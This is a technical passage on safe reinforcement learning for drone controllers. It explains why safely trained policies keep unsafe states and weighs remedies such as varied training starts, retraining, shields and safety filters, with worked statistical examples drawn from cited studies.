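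To be 95 percent confident that the crash rate is below 5 percent at all five wind levels, testers would need at least 90 crash-free flights at each level, or 450 in all. The flights would also have to be independent. Ninety flights on one windy afternoon share the same weather, battery and sensor calibration, so they are weaker evidence about other days than 90 independent flights would be.

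## Why safe training leaves unsafe states, and what reduces them

A test can find unsafe states without showing why they are unsafe, and the right remedy depends on the cause. A controller may stay unsafe in some states because training limited only the average risk, rarely visited those states, or let the task reward outweigh a small risk. The noise may also differ between training and use, and a neural network may approximate the right behaviour poorly where that behaviour changes abruptly. Several of these causes can affect the same controller. Neither rare visits during training nor network errors can explain the 775 unsafe states in the drone benchmark, because DynAbs does not train a network.

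### Limits on the average risk

Suppose a drone has 20 equally likely starting states, and its policy never crashes from 19 of them but always crashes from the other. The average crash risk is 5 percent, so the policy meets a 5 percent limit on average risk despite the one unsafe state.

Training with a constrained MDP limits a policy's expected cost, and maximizing reward tends to push the cost up to that limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) call a problem "tempting" if some policy that breaks the limit would get more reward than any policy that keeps it. They proved that in a tempting problem, the highest-reward policy that keeps the limit has an expected cost equal to it.

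Mixing two policies shows why safe training can leave unsafe states. Suppose one policy never crashes and earns 80, while another earns 100 but crashes on half its flights. Using the second policy on one flight in ten gives an average reward of 82 and a crash rate of exactly 5 percent, and using it less often would lower the reward. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a related proof that, in finite models with a limit on total risk, there is always an optimal policy that chooses randomly, once at the start, between at most two deterministic policies. One of the two may have a risk far above the limit.

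Discounting can weaken the limit further. Many methods give later violations less weight by multiplying by a factor γ below 1 for every step that passes. *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee* used a γ of 0.99 for a drone. With that factor, a crash at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049 of a crash, so a policy certain to crash at that step would meet a discounted limit of 0.05.

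A tester can detect averaging by sorting the results by starting state, or by groups of similar starting states, and looking at the worst group. The direct remedy is to set a limit for each state from which some policy could meet it. Another option is to limit tail risk, usually measured by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of outcomes.

A tail limit can fail to help if the only outcomes are "crash" and "no crash". If p is the average crash probability and the tail is the worst share a of flights, then

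CVaR = min(1, p/a)

which depends only on the average. Taking the tail over starting states instead does separate a policy with one disastrous start from a policy with a 5 percent risk everywhere.

| Measure of risk | One start of 20 always crashes | Every start has a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Worst 5% of flights | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 5% of starts | 1 | 0.05 |
| Worst single start | 1 | 0.05 |

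Even tail risk, the average risk over the worst starting states, can be low when one state is unsafe and there are many starting states. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, the worst 5 percent are 50 states. If one of these always leads to a crash and the other 49 are safe, the tail risk is only 0.02.

The evidence that these limits reduce crashes is weak. In He and colleagues' robot simulations, CVaR-CPO, which limits tail risk, crashed far more often than RCPO, which limits an average. The two methods differ in other ways, but limiting tail risk clearly did not guarantee fewer crashes. Instead of limiting an average, Zhang and colleagues required zero expected violations from every starting state where that is possible. They also changed the planning method, so their results do not isolate the effect of the new limit. In Gaussian wind, a per-state limit has to allow some risk.

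### States that training seldom visits

If each training flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing through a certain spot near a wall, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 flights all miss it. The network then chooses its action there by extrapolating from other states. Stronger wind after training might push one flight in 100 to that spot. Safe training can make this problem worse, because a policy that learns early to avoid walls gets little practice at recovering near them.

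The simplest remedy is to start training episodes from many different states. On the slippery grid, the policy trained this way had no avoidable unsafe states. When the dangerous states are hard to list in advance, an algorithm can search for them.

*Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) did this for Super Mario Bros. and gridworlds. The search looks for any path that completes the task and backs up whenever it reaches a failure. The points where it backed up are dangerous, but the finished path shows that escape is possible. The researchers placed the trained agent at these points and let it act for a limited number of steps, replacing 1 percent of its actions with random ones.

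To repair a policy, the team collected examples of safe behaviour near the states where it failed. The examples came from a pool of successful paths generated by a genetic algorithm, which varies and combines earlier paths. The agent then continued training on a mixture of these examples and its own experience.

In a gridworld with three rooms and lava, repair reduced the share of failed tests to 0.0062, while longer ordinary training brought no improvement. The text gives the share before repair as 0.16, but the axis of the accompanying chart ends at 0.03, so the true figure may be 0.016. In that case, repair cut failures by a factor of about 2.6, not 26.

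In the fourth level of the Mario game, the first round of repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, making the agent less safe overall. After a second round, only one test still failed, in three of the five repeated experiments. In the third level, the first round brought test failures close to zero, but the agent then died at a point that no test covered. A repaired policy therefore needs testing on new states as well as those used for the repair.

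Eniser, Lin and colleagues, in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, build the retraining into the original training. They generate pairs of states, one an easier version of the other, and run the policy several times from each. If the policy gets less reward from the easier state every time, they call the easier state a "bug". Up to half of the later training runs then start from bug states.

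Among policies with similar rewards, this retraining clearly reduced the number of bugs in two of six tasks and slightly reduced it in two more, with mixed results in the last two. A bug here means that the policy could have earned more reward, so it need not be a safety problem. Eniser and colleagues also used the same pool of states for retraining and for counting bugs, so the improvement may be smaller on other states. They warn that a retrained policy can forget how to act from its normal starting states, or overfit if there are only a few bugs to train on.

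### A task reward that outweighs a small risk

Suppose a short cut earns an extra reward g but adds a crash probability q, and a crash costs C, including the reward the drone can no longer earn. A policy that maximises expected reward takes the short cut whenever

q < g / C.

If C is ten times g, the policy takes any shortcut with an added risk below 10 percent. A risk of 3 percent passes the 0.95 safety test, and at 12 percent the policy takes the safer route. From 5 to 10 percent, the policy takes the shortcut and the state is unsafe. The drone's choice between the gap and the detour involves the same trade-off. To rule out every added risk of 5 percent or more, C must be at least 20 times the largest g that any shortcut offers.

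The reward can also conflict directly with the safety condition. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) rewarded a simulated Crazyflie drone for following a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The drone also had to stay within limits on speed, tilt and rotation. With no penalty for violations, it broke a limit in 82.8 percent of training steps. The best penalty they tried reduced this only to 67.0 percent, and training did not converge with penalties above 1.

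To test for this cause, an engineer can compute or train a second policy for safety alone, in the same model and with the same noise. If the unsafe states disappear, the task reward was probably responsible. With a separate limit on violations, the engineer doesn't have to choose a penalty for a crash, and in Mestres and colleagues' simulations this worked better than penalties. But if the limit applies to an average, the policy can still concentrate its risk in a few states.

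### Stronger or different wind

A policy that is safe in its training environment can fail in wind it wasn't trained in. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, which describes a process for judging whether a learned controller is fit for use. Their simulated drone had to fly around a tree to a target. It succeeded in 100 percent of baseline runs and 55 percent of runs in "heavy wind". After they added wind to the training, the success rate rose to 95 percent.

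A later paper, *RL-STPA* by Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), gives the original policy's results for each wind speed.

| Wind speed (m/s) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The 55 percent result is for wind of 9 metres per second, which the later paper calls "medium". The evidence of a steep fall is good, but the individual rates are imprecise because they appear to come from 20 runs each. At 95 percent confidence, 20 successes in 20 runs is consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 percent. With one failure in 20, the limit is 22 percent. The paper nonetheless concludes that the policy is safe to use in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, in conditions close to those it was trained in.

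Training with wind may not be the only reason for the improvement from 55 to 95 percent. According to the later paper, the team added 3 million training steps at each wind level to the original 20 million, and also a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. Training a comparison policy with the same extra steps and penalty, but no wind, would isolate the effect of the wind. The paper does not report such a comparison or any results after retraining.

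Success rates also did not reveal a violation. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. It did so in the baseline runs according to the 2025 presentation, but it came closer according to the 2026 paper, although every run succeeded. Testers should count violations separately from failures to finish the task.

Even without wind, the success rate fell to 90 percent when a cluster of three trees replaced the single tree. To find out which change causes a failure, a tester can vary the wind, the obstacles and the sensor errors one at a time, then in combination.

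### Errors in what the controller senses

Training in wind does not necessarily prepare a controller for observation noise. Liu and colleagues took policies trained to keep violations within a limit and searched for the most harmful sensor errors within a fixed range. Errors chosen to increase the policy's reward were especially effective at making it unsafe. This can happen in a "tempting" problem, where some behaviour earns more than the best permitted policy, because any such behaviour must break the limit. An operator who monitored only the reward would not notice the violations.

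They also derived a bound on the harm from one wrong reading. If the reading is off by at most ε, the expected cost of violations rises by no more than

2Lε × (pₛC + γC / (1 − γ)).

Here L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, pₛ is the highest probability that any action leads directly to a violation, and C is the maximum cost of a violation per step. The bound falls if the policy responds more smoothly or stays further from danger, but it is very conservative because it allows for a violation at every later step. With C = 1 and γ = 0.99, keeping the increase below 0.05 requires Lε to be below about 0.00025, so the error could shift only about 0.025 percent of the action probability.

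Liu and colleagues propose training the policy on the harmful readings. In their experiments, policies trained this way stayed within the safety limits better under attack. The attacks show what the worst errors can do, but they don't measure how often ordinary sensor noise causes a violation.

Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the sensor readings of a simulated drone that had to fly through a moving, rotating gate. They compared their method, DCRPO, with four others.

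| Method | No collision, no noise | No collision, most noise | Reached goal, no noise | Reached goal, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCRPO | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| DRL-RA | 100% | 96.4% | 92.8% | 83.6% |
| DRL-RS | 100% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 81.4% |
| DRIL | 99.6% | 95.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| DRL-CBF | 96.0% | 92.8% | 77.8% | 64.8% |

Three of the methods had no collisions without noise, so a noise-free test could not have distinguished them. At the highest noise level, two of them crashed in 3 to 4 percent of flights, and the third, DCRPO, crashed in 0.4 percent. The paper gives the number of flights per noise level as 1,000 in one place and 500 in another. Every rate is a multiple of 0.2 percent, which suggests 500. If so, DCRPO crashed twice, and its true crash rate could be up to about 1.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. All the rates are averages over random starts and gate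 movements, so the risk from any one state could be higher.

### Neural networks near a boundary

The correct action sometimes changes abruptly with a small change in state. A drone flying straight at a pole should swerve left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre. The output of many neural network controllers varies continuously with the state, so there is a narrow band of positions near the centre where the drone flies almost straight ahead.

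Suppose the ideal sideways push is −1 on one side of the centre line and +1 on the other, and the network's output can change by at most 10 per metre. If the drone needs a push of at least 0.5 to clear the pole, it will hit the pole from anywhere within 5 centimetres of the centre line, which makes a band of unsafe states 10 centimetres wide. If stronger wind raises the necessary push to 0.8, the band widens to 16 centimetres, even though the network and its error have not changed.

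A steeper response would narrow the band but make the controller more sensitive to sensor errors. At 100 per metre, the band for a push of 0.5 is only 1 centimetre wide, but a 1-centimetre error in the measured position can change the push by 1. Conversely, the smoothness that Liu and colleagues' bound favours can widen the band.

To measure the effect, a tester can compare the network with the policy it is meant to copy, using closely spaced states on both sides of the boundary. If both policies run on the same finite model, any state that is unsafe only for the network is due to the approximation. Adding training examples near the boundary helps show whether the network had too few examples there. If the error persists with plenty of examples, the network's form is the more likely cause.

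One remedy is to have the network choose between "left" and "right" instead of producing a push somewhere in between. Another is to use separate networks for different regions, as Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik did for their quadrotor. Their proofs are only indirect evidence that this helps, because a single controller may have been safe in places where the bounds were too loose to prove it.

### Shields and safety filters

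A shield or safety filter replaces the policy's risky actions while the machine runs, rather than changing the policy itself through retraining. This can help regardless of why the policy chose a bad action, as long as the shield describes the machine and the noise correctly.

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a risk budget. It first calculates the lowest risk achievable from each state under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. At every step, it permits only choices whose expected future risk fits within the remaining budget.

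Suppose the budget is 0.05, and the lowest achievable risk is 0.01 in clear air and 0.20 near a wall. Flying slowly leads to the wall with probability 0.1 and flying fast with probability 0.3. The expected risks are

slow: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029

fast: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067

so the shield permits slow flight and blocks fast flight. It would also permit a random choice that picks fast flight up to 55 percent of the time, because the average would still fit the budget. If the data were too scarce to rule out a 0.25 chance of drifting to the wall during slow flight, the worst-case risk would be 0.0575 and the shield would block that too.

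The budget limits the total risk from the starting state, so it does not remove every avoidable unsafe state. If a better policy could reduce the risk near the wall to 0.04, the shield could still permit a risk of 0.40 there during slow flight, since 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049. The whole flight would meet the limit, but the state near the wall would be an avoidable unsafe state. Removing such states requires a risk limit in every state where some policy can meet it.

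The shield also needs a way to rule out outcomes that never appeared in the samples. The paper assumes either that the possible transitions are known or that each has at least some minimum probability. For example, if the minimum is 1 percent and all the samples for an action land in one region, about 1,440 samples rule out a missing outcome with an error probability of one in a million. Gaussian gusts break the minimum-probability assumption because they can produce outcomes with arbitrarily small probability. The model would have to group the rare outcomes and treat them as failures, as DARSY does.

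The experiments covered six tasks, including versions of Pacman and a gridworld with bombs, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from point estimates often broke the required safety threshold when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met the threshold, using learned intervals with an overall confidence of 95 percent. Each evaluation measured the safety rate over only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 are safe, they only support the claim that the failure rate is below 18 percent, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured rates.

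Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a different kind of filter, which predicts the drone's motion about 0.4 seconds ahead. If the policy's action could lead to a violation, the filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the drone on a safe path to a set of states where it can remain safe. The filter needs an upper limit on the prediction error at each step, rather than probabilities.

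The filter also ran during training. The policy lost reward whenever the filter corrected it, and every training run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. In simulation, 0.22 percent of training steps broke a limit, compared with 67.0 percent for the best penalty without a filter. The remaining violations occurred because the filter's limits had been relaxed slightly so that it could always find a solution. In 100 simulated test flights with the filter on, no policy broke a limit. With the filter off, every policy did, including those trained with it. Tests of such a controller should therefore include the filter, and a separate test should show what happens if the filter fails.

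The team then flew a real Crazyflie five times with each controller. Prediction errors reached 0.1267, but because of outliers the team set the filter's limit at 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. The filter's guarantee therefore did not cover the largest errors they had measured. If the errors were Gaussian, about one step in 740 would exceed the limit, or about one step in every two 375-step flights. With frequent outliers, the true rate could be higher.

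### The cost in task performance

A filter can reduce performance if the policy keeps trying actions that the filter blocks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that policies trained without the filter earned less reward once it was on. Training with the filter increased reward by up to 7.3 percent in simulation and up to 20 percent on the real drone, compared with adding the filter after ordinary training without a penalty. The gains over policies trained with the best penalties were only 2.0 percent in simulation and 1.5 percent in real flight. Training with the filter needed fewer steps, but each step took five times as long in the simpler simulation.

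Robust shields reduce reward partly because data is limited. In the shielding experiments, agents with robust shields built from few samples earned less reward than agents whose shield used the true probabilities, and the difference shrank as the number of samples grew. In slippery Pacman, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield could meet the limit.

The rest of the cost depends on how much safer than the limit a policy can be. A proof in the same paper mixes a rewarding policy with a safer fallback. If the first exceeds the permitted risk by d and the fallback is below it by k, the fallback has to control a share of flights equal to

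d / (d + k).

If the risk limit is 5 percent, a mixture of a high-reward policy with an 8 percent risk and a fallback with a 1 percent risk has to use the fallback 43 percent of the time. If stronger wind raises the fallback's risk to 4 percent and the other policy's risk stays the same, that share rises to 75 percent. The mixture meets the limit only on average, but the example shows why staying within the limit means giving up more reward as noise grows. Once even the safest policy has a risk above 5 percent, no mixture meets the limit.

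### States that no remedy makes safe

The same argument applies to every remedy that leaves the noise and the available actions unchanged. A policy combined with a shield still chooses one of the available actions at each step, so the combination is itself a policy in the model. If s is an unavoidable unsafe state, then

P_shielded(s, n) ≤ Pmax(s, n) < δ.

The same upper limit applies to retraining, varied starts and a larger network. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that it also applies to methods that use memory or random choices.

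In the single-axis model, for example, the drone 5 units from a wall at a velocity of 10 would need its maximum push raised from 4 to more than 10 to avoid the wall in the next step in calm air. A speed limit of 6 would also work in calm air, by keeping the drone out of that state. If the drone braked fully from a speed of 6 when it was 5 units away, it would move 4 units closer in the first step and no closer in the second.

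Controllers can reduce how often a flight enters an unavoidable unsafe state, and so can operators, by restricting the wind, speed or starting positions. Such restrictions also affect test results. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues started their simulated test flights only in states that the filter had certified as safe. This is a reasonable way to judge the filter where it can work, but the result of zero violations does not apply to a drone that starts in any other state.
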